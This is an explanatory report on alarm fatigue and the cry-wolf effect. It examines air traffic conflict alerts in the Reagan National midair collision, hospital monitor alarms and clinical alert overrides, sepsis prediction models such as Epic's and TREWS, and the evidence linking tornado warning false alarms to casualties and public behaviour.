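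| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 | The conflict alert begins |
| About 20 | The controller asks the helicopter crew if they can see the jet |
| 17 | The controller tells them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter presses a microphone switch, which blocks most of the message |
| Shortly afterwards | The instructor pilot says they can see the jet and asks again for visual separation |
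| About 6 | The instructor pilot asks the other pilot to move left |
| About 1 | The jet's crew notice the helicopter |

The aircraft were 1.6 miles apart on converging courses when the conflict alert began, but the controller never issued a safety alert. This is an urgent radio message that begins with the words "traffic alert" and, if possible, tells the pilot which way to turn or whether to climb. Soper (2026), the head of the NTSB's air traffic control group, concludes in the presentation *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the controller should have issued one, and adds that it might have given one or both crews time to avoid the collision.

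Very little time remained when the controller spoke to the helicopter. According to research cited by Allendoerfer and colleagues, a radio exchange about traffic takes about 11 seconds on average, and an aircraft that is about to land needs another 10 to 12 seconds to level off and start climbing. The total of 21 to 23 seconds is slightly more than the time that remained. But a pilot can act before the exchange is over, and a small change in either aircraft's path could have been enough.

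### Had the controller stopped taking alerts seriously?

Conflict alerts were common in the tower. In the half hour before the collision, the alert tone was audible during 18 of the controller's radio transmissions, though one alert could last through several transmissions. Radar data for the final 18 minutes show five separate alerts, or about one every four minutes. Controllers told the NTSB that they often got alerts about aircraft on diverging paths, and that alerts continued after they had dealt with the conflict.

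Visual separation was an obvious source of nuisance alerts at Reagan National, where controllers used it as their main way of keeping helicopters apart from aeroplanes in good weather. Allendoerfer and colleagues had pointed out in 2007 that alert software cannot detect when a controller is using visual separation, so it gives alerts about aircraft whose pilots can see each other and are keeping clear. The controller had reason to think the alert on 29 January was one of these, since the helicopter crew had said they could see the jet.

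The NTSB was concerned that frequent alerts had made controllers less responsive. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wilson, 2026), the presentation by the head of the NTSB's human performance group, lists desensitisation as "a concern". The analysis in Homendy's testimony cites Allendoerfer and colleagues' estimate that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts are nuisance alerts, but does not mention that these figures were upper limits for two kinds of facility. The analysis does not conclude that desensitisation affected the controller in this accident.

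The six-second delay is poor evidence of a cry-wolf effect. The controller was finishing an exchange with another helicopter when the alert began, and he spoke to the Black Hawk almost immediately afterward. He may not have been responding to the alert, because he recalled noticing the conflict while scanning the traffic. His assistant remembered hearing both the alert and his question to the Black Hawk, but that does not show that the alert prompted the question.

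If the alerts affected the controller's judgement, the effect is more likely to appear in what he said than in how quickly he said it. He asked a question when the situation called for an urgent warning. A controller who had heard fewer needless alerts might have treated this one as evidence that visual separation was failing. But heavy workload or the pilot's earlier assurance could also explain the question, and there is no way to test whether fewer alerts would have changed his response.

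Being able to check an alert protects people from the cry-wolf effect only if the check is reliable. In the chemical plant experiments, a check always revealed the truth. The controller also checked the danger, but he relied on a pilot's answer, which misled him. The pilot was probably looking at a different aircraft or had not found the jet at all. An Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes reported distant traffic in sight before he had seen it, and the NTSB thinks the pilot in the accident had probably developed the same habit.

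Years of close encounters without a collision may also have made the situation seem normal. The NTSB counted 348 occasions between January 2018 and February 2025 when an aeroplane and a helicopter flying one of two routes near the airport came within 500 feet of each other. An alert that sounded only on these occasions would almost never have preceded a collision, although each alert would have deserved urgent attention.

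The NTSB's formal statement of probable cause, as AVweb reports it, blames the FAA for placing a helicopter route close to a runway approach, failing to review such routes regularly, and failing to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. The lack of a timely safety alert was a contributing factor, according to FLYING's *NTSB Cites Multiple Factors Behind Washington Midair Collision*. The accident shows that a tower with frequent nuisance alerts can fail to stop a collision after a correct alert, but it cannot show that the nuisance alerts caused that failure.

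### Alerts that tell people what to do

A month later, in March 2025, airline crews approaching the same airport received collision alerts in the cockpit when no other aircraft was nearby. Some crews followed the alerts and broke off their landings. The alerts came from each aircraft's own collision avoidance system, which works separately from the controller's conflict alert.

In the most serious situations, the cockpit system gives pilots a specific instruction, such as to climb, and they are trained on when they must obey it. A conflict alert only warns a controller that two aircraft may be in conflict. Under FAA rules, a controller who judges the aircraft to be unsafely close must issue a safety alert. Doubts about the conflict alert can therefore affect the controller's decision in a way that cockpit procedures are meant to prevent.

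The contrast does not prove that firm instructions overcome the cry-wolf effect. Cockpit crews hear far fewer collision alerts than controllers in a busy tower, and these crews were flying into an airport where a collision had just killed 67 people. Obeying a false alert also causes delay, because an aircraft that abandons a landing has to rejoin the queue. Designers accept some missed alerts to avoid dangerous false instructions, and cockpit systems suppress collision alerts close to the ground. The NTSB has asked the FAA to study whether a newer version of these systems could keep working at lower altitudes.

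### Changes since the collision

The NTSB concluded that showing controllers how severe a conflict is would reduce their mental workload and probably speed up their response to the most critical alerts. In a letter to the FAA dated 17 February 2026, it recommended making conflict alerts more noticeable and meaningful according to the severity of the conflict (A-26-20) and training controllers to use the improved system (A-26-21). The NTSB requested a reply within 90 days.

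In 2006, the NTSB recommended redesigning conflict alerts and low-altitude warnings after investigating 11 accidents in which controllers had not noticed an alert or had not responded properly. Allendoerfer and colleagues proposed their three levels for the FAA the following year. In 2025, the tower at Reagan National still had a single signal for every conflict. An FAA manager told investigators that software improvements were available to provide different colours or sounds depending on which algorithm had detected the conflict.

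Giving each algorithm its own sound would be simpler than calculating the probability of a collision, as a likelihood alarm does, but it might not separate urgent conflicts from harmless ones very well. Two aircraft under visual separation can be close together and safe, so a proximity alert could become as routine as the present signal. The FAA could check this by replaying recorded traffic and counting how often each algorithm would have triggered an alert. It would then need to test whether controllers respond better to the new alerts after hearing them for weeks.

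The FAA has already closed the part of the helicopter route where the collision happened, and in January 2026 it published a rule restricting the use of two runways while helicopters operate nearby, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. These changes keep aircraft apart without relying on anyone's response to an alert. They should also reduce nuisance alerts at Reagan National, because fewer helicopters will pass close to landing jets.

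## Hospitals: alarm counts, overridden alerts and sepsis prediction

The West African controllers received 315 conflict alerts in 11 months. A single intensive care bed can produce that many audible alarms in two days. Hospital staff also receive written prompts from electronic patient records and predictions from machine-learning models designed to detect early signs of serious illness. Like the controllers, they can usually check an alert, but a nurse may have to leave one patient to check on another.

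### Alarms from bedside monitors

A bedside monitor gives an alarm when a measurement such as heart rate or blood oxygen goes outside set limits, or when its software detects an abnormal heart rhythm. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors gave 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

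Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false. The share ranged from 32% of alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping, to 97% of alarms for one kind of slow heartbeat. One patient produced 45% of all the alarms because the monitor kept undercounting heartbeats that were faint on most of its electrodes. Even without this patient, at least 80% of the alarms would have been false.

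Even true alarms seldom required treatment. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, the monitors gave 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. Only 12 of these episodes lasted at least 30 seconds, and guidelines do not recommend drug treatment for shorter ones. The monitors gave about 3,500 alarms for this rhythm, so roughly one in 300 signalled an episode long enough to treat. But the 12 long episodes occurred in six patients, five of whom died.

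Correct alarms caused some of the worst noise. One patient had a persistent irregular heartbeat of about 130 to 135 beats per minute, and the monitor's upper limit was 130. Nobody raised the limit or turned off the sound for the irregular-rhythm alarm, so the monitor gave an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

Drew and colleagues describe a death that brought alarm fatigue to public attention in 2010. A patient's monitor gave several low heart rate alarms before a cardiac arrest, but nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. However, staff could fail to recall an alarm for other reasons, and a count of alarms does not show how anyone responded, so a test of alarm fatigue has to measure both exposure to alarms and the response to them.

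### Timing nurses on video

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, measured how often alarms were nonactionable and how quickly nurses responded to alarms at a US children's hospital. They filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours, with up to six cameras in a patient's room. Reviewers watched the recordings and classed an alarm as actionable if it was correct and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. In the intensive care unit, 13% of alarms about patients' conditions were actionable, compared with 1% on the general ward.

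The researchers then examined alarms that could have signalled an emergency and sounded when no doctor or nurse was in the room. For each one, they timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window or door, and counted the patient's non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours.

| Non-actionable alarms in the past two hours | Alarms timed | Half answered within | 90% answered within |
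|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min |
| Intensive care, 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min |
| Intensive care, 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 min | 32.0 min |
| Ward, 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| Ward, 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| Ward, 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

In intensive care, nurses took longer to respond at each higher level of alarm exposure. On the ward, the typical response was no slower after 80 alarms than after a few, but the slowest responses were much slower after 80. One statistical test compared each nurse only with themselves, so differences between generally quick and slow nurses cannot explain the pattern.

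Almost none of the alarms on the ward needed action, however many there were. The groups therefore differed mainly in how many alarms the nurses had received, which fits alarm fatigue better than a cry-wolf effect. But the two are hard to separate here, because each useless alarm also gives a nurse more reason to expect the same patient's next one to be useless.

Several other things could produce the same pattern. A nurse may have spent the past hour with a patient whose monitor keeps sounding, while other patients waited. The nurse may also know that a restless child is setting off alarms by moving. The researchers had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or severity of illness, and they deliberately approached nurses whose patients had many alarms. The nurses also knew they were on camera, although only four said this had made them respond faster.

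The same group then ran a larger study of 38 nurses and 100 patients, which did adjust for such factors. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that this time, exposure to non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time, but other circumstances affected it a great deal.

| Circumstance | Median response | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
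| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 min | 10.4 min for other alarms |
| Nurse has one patient | 3.5 min | 10.6 min with more than two |
| Nurse has under a year's experience | 4.4 min | 8.8 min with more |
| An earlier alarm from the patient needed action | 5.5 min | 10.7 min if none did |
| No family in the room | 6.3 min | 11.7 min with family present |

Bonafide and colleagues think nurses intuitively judge how likely an alarm is to mean a threat to life, and the evidence suggests they judge well. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, and nurses answered these in under a minute on average, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*. A ten-minute median response time therefore does not mean a child in danger waited ten minutes. But a single misjudgement could be fatal, and 50 alarms are too few to show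 how often nurses make one.

The larger study does not rule out alarm fatigue. It tested how alarms in the previous two hours affected nurses, most of whom had been hearing such alarms for years. Nurses in their first year responded twice as fast as the others. Experienced nurses may have become fatigued, or they may have learned which alarms can wait, and response times alone do not show which.

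Nurses' own reasons suggest that they often ignore alarms deliberately. Becker's Hospital Review described an observational study in which nine nurses on a children's ward chose not to respond to 67% of alarms. They most often said this was because the situation was reassuring, for instance because a medical team was already in the room.

### Fewer alarms

Hospitals can reduce alarms sharply by changing a limit or adding a delay. Dartmouth-Hitchcock's *Alarm Management* reports that setting the blood-oxygen limit at 80% instead of 88% reduced alarms by 88%. Waiting 15 seconds before sounding an alarm removed 71% of the rest. Together, the two changes leave about three or four of every 100 original alarms. Monitors gave 4.2 alarms per patient-day with settings chosen for general surveillance, compared with 83 with intensive care settings.

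Delaying an alarm does little harm if the danger lasts much longer than the delay. In the San Francisco data, 91% of alarms for one change in the heart trace lasted no more than a minute, but the change counts as a sign that the heart muscle is short of blood only if it lasts at least a minute. A one-minute delay would therefore have removed these short alarms without missing anything that met the definition. Lowering the oxygen limit is riskier, because a patient whose oxygen settles at 82% would never set off an alarm.

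The Dartmouth-Hitchcock figures are counts of alarms. They don't measure whether nurses answered the remaining alarms faster or whether patients did better. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* measured how intensive care nurses responded to alarms before and after they received written guidance. It counted a response as effective if the nurse checked and interpreted the alarm, then dealt with its cause or told a doctor. Effective responses rose from 39% to 47%, so nurses still silenced, delayed or ignored more than half of the alarms. The before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the effect of the guidance from that of anything else that changed in between.

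Wearable sensors are bringing continuous monitoring to ordinary wards. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found 48 studies that examined the effects of alerts from these devices. The effects were mostly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in four. In some hospitals, staff disabled the alarms because earlier experience had exhausted them.

### Prompts in the electronic record

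When a doctor prescribes a drug or opens a patient's record, the software may display a warning about an interaction or a reminder about a vaccine. The doctor can accept or override it. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites studies in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug alerts. One common explanation is that clinicians may have too much information to pick out what matters. Another is that they may stop noticing an alert they have seen many times.

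Ancker and colleagues studied three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community clinics around New York. These clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. They typically accepted about a fifth of the reminders and fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

Each additional reminder that clinicians received per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate. Separately, acceptance was 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of visits a clinician handled in a year made no detectable difference to acceptance.

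Workload may still be harmful. Visits per year mostly reflect how many days a clinician works at the clinic, and a part-time doctor can be just as rushed as a full-time one. The records contained no measure of time pressure or interruptions.

A 30% drop in the acceptance rate means a much smaller drop in the number of reminders accepted. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. With 4.2 reminders and a 30% lower acceptance rate, a clinician would accept about 8% fewer reminders per visit. Clinicians may only have time to act on a certain number of reminders per visit, however many appear. If so, an added reminder would mostly displace another, and the acceptance rate would fall without any loss of trust.

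Low acceptance of reminders could cause repeats as well as result from them. A reminder that a clinician overrides may appear again at the next visit, whereas one that the clinician acts on is less likely to return. Clinicians overrode 88% of a reminder's later appearances for the same patient if they had overridden it the first time, compared with 52% if they had accepted it.

Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders for at least six months to test whether clinicians stop noticing a familiar alert. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccine reminder, probably because more patients had been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. But six reminders are a small sample, and in an earlier experiment by Embi and Leonard (2012), doctors' response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

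### When overriding is right

Doctors can have good reason to override an alert. The patient may already have had the vaccine that a reminder recommends, and a warning about two drugs is of little use if the patient has taken both for years without trouble. If only one alert in 20 deserves action, a clinician who made no mistakes would override 95% of them. Ancker and colleagues could not review a million alerts by hand, so they did not know which overrides were mistakes.

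A fall in the override rate is just as hard to interpret. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate dropped from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts. Suppose pharmacists had been accepting seven of every 100 alerts, and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode. They would then accept seven of the remaining 50, an override rate of 86%, without treating any of them differently. Retiring the alerts still saves the pharmacists time, but the lower rate is not evidence that they became more responsive.

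Better evidence comes from reviewers who judge whether each override was appropriate. In one such review (Miller et al., 2011), the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides of drug alerts was the number of noncritical alerts that appeared at the same time. This supports removing minor alerts, at least when they would appear alongside serious ones.

Surveys that ask staff how tired they are of alerts can also mislead. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reports interviews in which some staff said useless alerts caused them no fatigue because they did not rely on them. A survey would count these staff as untroubled, although they might also ignore a useful alert. Proposed remedies include ranking alerts by severity, requiring a reason for overriding serious ones, and using machine learning to suppress those a prescriber usually rejects. *Integrating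 clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, reports that each has proved feasible in studies at single sites. However, suppression based on past rejections would also hide alerts that the prescriber has been wrong to reject.

### Epic's first sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early antibiotics save lives, but the first signs resemble those of many milder illnesses. Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records at many US hospitals, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

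*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) was 0.63. AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. Only about 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, a measure called positive predictive value (PPV).

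Correct alerts were often useless because doctors had already begun treatment. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. It also appears to have picked up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

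The dispute with Epic was partly about which cases to count as sepsis. Epic had judged the model by billing codes for sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher there said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that this definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported too many. The pandemic may have made the model less accurate, but the paper notes that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are overstretched.

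### TREWS and the value of a prompt response

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, had much better results. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied it at five hospitals that monitored 590,736 patients. Their main comparison covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics, according to the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. After adjusting for severity of illness, Adams and colleagues found that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours.

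This result cannot show by itself that the alerts saved lives. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so it compares quick responses with slow ones, not hospitals with and without TREWS. Clinicians also chose which alerts to confirm quickly. They may have been slowest with patients who had several illnesses, whose sepsis was hard to recognise and who were more likely to die anyway. A well-staffed unit may both confirm alerts sooner and give better care in other ways. Statistical adjustment can account for such differences only if the hospital recorded them.

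Staff engaged with TREWS far more than with many other alerts. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of its 31,591 alerts, 73% of them within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. The 2026 commentary reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. This gap fits the laboratory experiments on PPV, but the systems differed in more than accuracy. Nurses and intensive care doctors helped design TREWS around their work, and the hospitals supported it.

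TREWS also became more accurate by alerting later. Clinicians had asked for fewer premature alerts, so the version at one hospital alerted them only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared. As with collision warnings, later alerts leave less time to act.

### Epic's second model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can train on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it did better than the first version at every site and threshold. It lost little accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a related blood test.

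| System | Visits with an alert | Sepsis cases caught | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic, first version (Michigan) | 18% | 33% | 12% |
| TREWS (five hospitals) | about 7% | 82% | 38% of evaluated alerts |
| Epic, second version (four systems) | about 5–19% | 60% | 13–26% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the studies defined sepsis differently and clinicians who had seen the TREWS alerts judged whether those alerts were right. The researchers also chose the 60% level. Catching 60% required a threshold score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so if a hospital copied another's threshold, its alerts could perform very differently.

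The low base rate of sepsis still limits positive predictive value (PPV). At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the odds of sepsis were about 14 times higher after an alert, compared with about 5 times higher at Oregon Health & Science University. Yet PPV was lower at MetroHealth (20% against 26%) because only 1.8% of its patients in the analysis developed sepsis, compared with 6.4% in Oregon.

These figures count one alert per visit. If the software alerted staff at every score above the threshold, they would receive 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. In a simulation, silencing further alerts about the same patient for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones much more accurate. The model also gives no usable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and this requirement excluded up to 30% of sepsis cases at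 one site. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 health organisations still used the first.

Some hospitals accept more missed cases to keep clinicians attentive to alerts. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department where false alarms from an earlier tool had led clinicians to disengage. The team chose a threshold for the replacement tool that was intended to avoid alert fatigue. The new alert caught 76% of cases, just short of the team's 80% goal. The value of that tradeoff depends on how much better clinicians responded to the new alert.

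### Trials of patient outcomes

Randomised trials give better evidence about whether alerts help, but few exist. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only three of 11 studies of emergency sepsis alerts measured care or patient outcomes.

A randomised trial by Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) tested a sepsis alert that appeared in emergency patients' records and also notified a pharmacist. Among 598 patients with sepsis, it cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients in the alert group also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1 days, compared with 22.5). Because the pharmacist could follow up on the prescription, the trial does not show what effect the alert would have had alone. A trial in Thailand found a smaller effect. The alert raised the share of patients who received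 antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%, but the median time fell by only four minutes.

A third trial, which tested a system called InSight in intensive care, reported that 9.0% of patients died in hospital with the system and 21.3% without it. That is a remarkably large effect for a warning, and the trial needs to be repeated. *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* cite this trial but caution that early prediction could also lead doctors to give unnecessary antibiotics.

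*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 meta-analysis, found a 19% lower risk of death with sepsis alerts across 18 studies, and no clear change in intensive care admissions. But hospitals often introduce alerts together with training and new treatment rules, which may account for much of the association.

*An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection* (2026) reports that deaths among patients with sepsis in Lausanne fell on wards that used an AI system, but not on control wards. This comparison makes a general improvement in care a less likely explanation. But the system came with a standard treatment pathway, and it mainly classified past records and displayed the quality of care on dashboards, so the result is weak evidence about alerts that interrupt people.

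Hospitals also use AI to predict cardiac arrest. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) describes a one-year trial in which 2,906 patients on general wards set off alerts that staff were free to ignore. About 1.1% of patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours had an arrest, compared with 2.1% of the rest. As in the TREWS study, clinicians' responses determined each patient's group. The trial might also have counted patients who had an arrest before anyone could respond as patients whose alerts staff ignored, which would exaggerate the benefit.

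*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) describes a plan for a better test, a trial at several South Korean hospitals. Groups of patients move from ordinary care to care with alerts at randomly assigned times, so clinicians' responses do not determine who is in which group. The trial can therefore measure the effect of introducing the alerts, including any harm from false ones.

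## Public warnings: tornadoes, earthquakes and air raids

The share of tornado warnings that turn out to be false differs between places and years, and US government records list the deaths and injuries from each tornado. Researchers can use these differences to look for a cry-wolf effect on casualties, which matter far more than response times. They rely on existing differences because it would be unethical to send extra false warnings to some towns. The places also differ in other ways that could affect casualties, such as their housing and their distance from a hospital.

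Most of these warnings come from people who use automated sensors. Forecasters at the US National Weather Service issue tornado warnings after studying radar and reports from spotters. Officials decide when to tell residents to evacuate and, in Ukraine, when to sound air-raid alerts. Earthquake early warnings are automated, because strong shaking can arrive within seconds of the first detection. Results for forecasters' warnings may not fully apply to automated ones, since people may be more or less forgiving of a forecaster's mistake than of a machine's.

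The Weather Service reports a false alarm ratio, the share of tornado warnings with no tornado in the warned area during the warned period. This ratio equals 1 − PPV and differs from the false alarm rate. *False alarms and close calls* gives a national ratio of 0.76 for 2003, or a PPV of 24%.

### False alarms and tornado casualties

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, analysed US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They tested whether a tornado killed or injured more people if the area had a higher false alarm ratio. Simmons, in *The Economic and Societal Impacts of Tornadoes*, describes the method used in this research. It treats deaths as counts that are usually zero, using a Poisson regression, and uses a related model for injuries, which vary more widely. In simplified form:

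ln(expected deaths) = a + b × false alarm ratio + effects of other factors

The other factors include the tornado's strength, the length of its path, the time of day, the month, the county's population and economy, and whether forecasters issued a warning. If b is positive, otherwise similar tornadoes kill more people where a larger share of recent warnings were false.

Simmons and Sutter found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the false alarm ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, depending on the area and period used to calculate the ratio. Simmons's later work gives smaller but still statistically significant increases of 10% for deaths and 9% for injuries. For comparison, *The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes* (Sutter and Simmons, 2010) associates a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of mobile homes with 36% more deaths.

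These estimates depend heavily on a few disasters. Only 347 of the almost 21,000 tornadoes in Sutter and Simmons's data killed anyone, and 41 of them caused half the deaths. In their regression, tornadoes with 16 to 20 minutes' warning killed 57% more people than similar tornadoes with no warning. A long warning is unlikely to be that harmful, so these tornadoes were probably more dangerous in ways the regression did not capture. It may also have missed differences between areas with many false alarms and areas with few.

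Cho and Kurdzo (2019), in *Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes*, found a similar association in data from 1998 to 2017. They estimate that casualties are about 6% higher when the false alarm ratio is ten percentage points higher, and that a warning reduces casualties by 55%. They also found more false alarms where the radar picture was less detailed, mostly in places further from a radar. If those places are also further from hospitals, slower treatment could explain some of the extra deaths.

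In their equation, false alarms raise casualties by the same percentage whether or not forecasters had warned of the tornado. If the cry-wolf effect is the cause, false alarms should make little difference to casualties in tornadoes that came without warning, because people had no warning to ignore. Analysing these tornadoes separately would be a good test.

### Fewer false alarms or fewer missed tornadoes

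After 2011, forecasters began to require stronger evidence before issuing a tornado warning, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. The false alarm ratio fell from 73% to 70%, while the share of tornadoes with a warning fell from 75% to 58%. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit.

Cho and Kurdzo's estimates allow a rough calculation of the effect. Let F be the false alarm ratio and D the share of tornadoes that come with a warning. Then:

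relative casualties = e^(0.579 × F) × (1 − 0.55 × D)

After 2011, false alarms fell but more tornadoes were missed. The first change would reduce casualties by less than 2% and the second would increase them by about 16%, for a net rise of about 14%.

The actual harm was probably smaller, because this calculation treats all tornadoes alike. In the period Cho and Kurdzo studied, forecasters warned of 67% of the weakest tornadoes but at least 95% of those in the three strongest categories. If most of the extra missed tornadoes were weak, they would have harmed few people. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and warning times affected casualties by about the same amount. They concluded that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more of one error to get less of the other.

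### Do residents know the false alarm ratio?

False alarms can reduce people's confidence in a warning system only if people notice them. Participants in many laboratory experiments learn after every trial whether an alarm was true. But Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) point out in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* that nobody tells the public when a tornado warning turns out to be false.

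Trainor and colleagues telephoned 804 people in the weeks after 17 severe storms or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010. They asked people to rate how often false alarms happened in their area, from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), and 65% answered 1 or 2. In most of these areas, the official false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that were false, was more than half. After adjusting for factors such as age and trust in local weather forecasters, they found no significant link between people's ratings and this ratio.

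Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, found an even larger gap between perceived and actual false alarm ratios in four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Participants estimated the ratio at 39% on average, while the true average for their counties was about 87%. The correlation between the perceived and actual ratios was almost zero. About 30% of participants lived in counties where every tornado warning over five years had been false.

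People may define a false alarm differently from the official measure. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning that did not come true, and 35% described one that should not have been issued. Another 7% mentioned siren tests or faults. A resident who sees a funnel cloud that never touches the ground may consider the tornado warning correct, although the Weather Service counts it as a false alarm.

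The official measure can also make warnings look more useful to a household than they are. According to Cho and Kurdzo, the average warning since October 2007 has covered 967 square kilometres. A tornado in the fourth of six strength categories damages an average of about 6 square kilometres, or less than 1% of that area. Even when a warning is correct, the tornado misses almost everyone in the warned area.

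### Do false alarms change what people do?

Trainor and colleagues also asked people whether they had done anything to protect themselves, their family or their property. People were less likely to have acted in counties with a higher false alarm ratio, but their own impression of how often false alarms happened did not predict whether they acted. Lim and colleagues asked a similar question about a past tornado and found no significant link with the official ratio. The table converts their published results into the change in the odds of acting when the ratio is ten percentage points higher.

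| Survey | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues | −18% | −29% to −6% |
| Lim and colleagues, first pair of surveys | +6% | −3% to +15% |
| Lim and colleagues, second pair of surveys | +3% | −6% to +13% |

The intervals barely overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the interval for Trainor and colleagues is probably too narrow. Everyone in a county had the same false alarm ratio, so the survey compared only 17 ratios, and the paper mentions no adjustment for this. The events also ranged from false alarms to violent tornadoes, and the analysis did not adjust for their strength. If the counties with more false alarms had milder events, their residents had less reason to take shelter.

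A weakness of Lim and colleagues' surveys is that they relied on people's memory of a tornado that could have happened long before. Trainor and colleagues interviewed people within a month of the tornado, but only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part, and people who agree to a half-hour interview about tornadoes may take warnings unusually seriously.

If people do not know the official ratio, it is unclear why it would affect their behaviour. They may copy their neighbours. In a town where few people go to the basement when the siren sounds, a newcomer may learn to stay upstairs without counting false alarms. The ratio may also be correlated with something else about the place that affects behaviour. Trainor and colleagues advise caution and call for other researchers to check the result.

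Lim and colleagues found that people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. So were people who thought tornado alerts were accurate, although the two beliefs should have opposite effects. People who follow the weather closely may remember more false alarms and also take more precautions. Some people may also give high answers to every question. Neither explanation implies that false alarms make people safer.

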